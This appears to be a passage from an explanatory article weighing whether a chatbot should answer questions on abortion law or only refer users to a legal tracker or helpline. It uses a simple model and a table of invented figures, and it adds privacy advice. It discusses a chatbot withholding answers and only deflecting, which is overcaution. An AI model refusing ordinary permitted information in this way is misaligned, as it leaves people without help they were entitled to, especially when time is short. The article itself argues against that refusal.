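A developer worried about outdated answers could have a chatbot refer every question about abortion law to a legal tracker or helpline instead of answering it. Whether that is wise depends on how many people follow the referral and how accurate the chatbot's own answer would be.

Let f be the share of users who open the tracker, c the chance that the tracker is right, and a the chance that the chatbot's answer is right. If people who open the tracker believe it over the chatbot, the share who end up with correct information is:

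- f × c with a referral alone
- f × c + (1 − f) × a with an answer and a referral

The share of users who follow the referral, f, may be lower when the chatbot also gives an answer, because people who already have an answer have less reason to click. The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that 50% of users follow a referral given alone, that 20% follow one given with an answer, and that the tracker is right 95% of the time. Both of these shares of users are far above the 1% Pew found for links in summaries.

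| What 1,000 users receive | Right information | Wrong information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral alone | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Referral, with an answer that is right 95% of the time | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Referral, with an answer that is right 80% of the time | 830 | 170 | 0 |
| Referral, with an answer that is right 50% of the time | 590 | 410 | 0 |

Compared with a referral alone, including an answer that is 80% accurate gives 355 more people the right information and 145 more the wrong information. The answer is worth including unless a wrong one does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. An answer that is 50% accurate misinforms 385 more people and helps only 115 more, so a referral alone would usually be better.

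A chatbot that has searched and found a current source should give both the answer and the link. If it must rely on memory for a law that changes often, it has less justification for stating a rule. It could instead name the latest legal development it knows of and send the user to a tracker that shows when it was last updated.

A referral without an answer is more harmful when time is short. Baden gave Salon the example of a Louisiana resident who could travel to Florida or Georgia for an abortion before six weeks. If she loses several days to a broken link or an unanswered call, she may have to travel much farther. A good answer would include the six-week limit and a reminder to confirm it with the clinic first, followed by the clinic finder.

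The most private option depends on whether the user has already asked a chatbot. If/When/How warns that AI companies may store or share what people type, so someone worried about surveillance has a reason to go directly to a confidential helpline. Once she has typed her question, withholding the answer does not undo the disclosure, and sending her elsewhere adds another record to her browser history or call log.

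Legal trackers can also collect information about their visitors. The Center for Reproductive Rights' map uses a visitor's IP address to guess her state, although the Center says it stores no information and lets visitors opt out. If/When/How recommends using a private browser and, if it is safe, deleting search histories and call logs. When a user mentions a controlling partner or fear of prosecution, a chatbot could give that advice in one sentence before the link.
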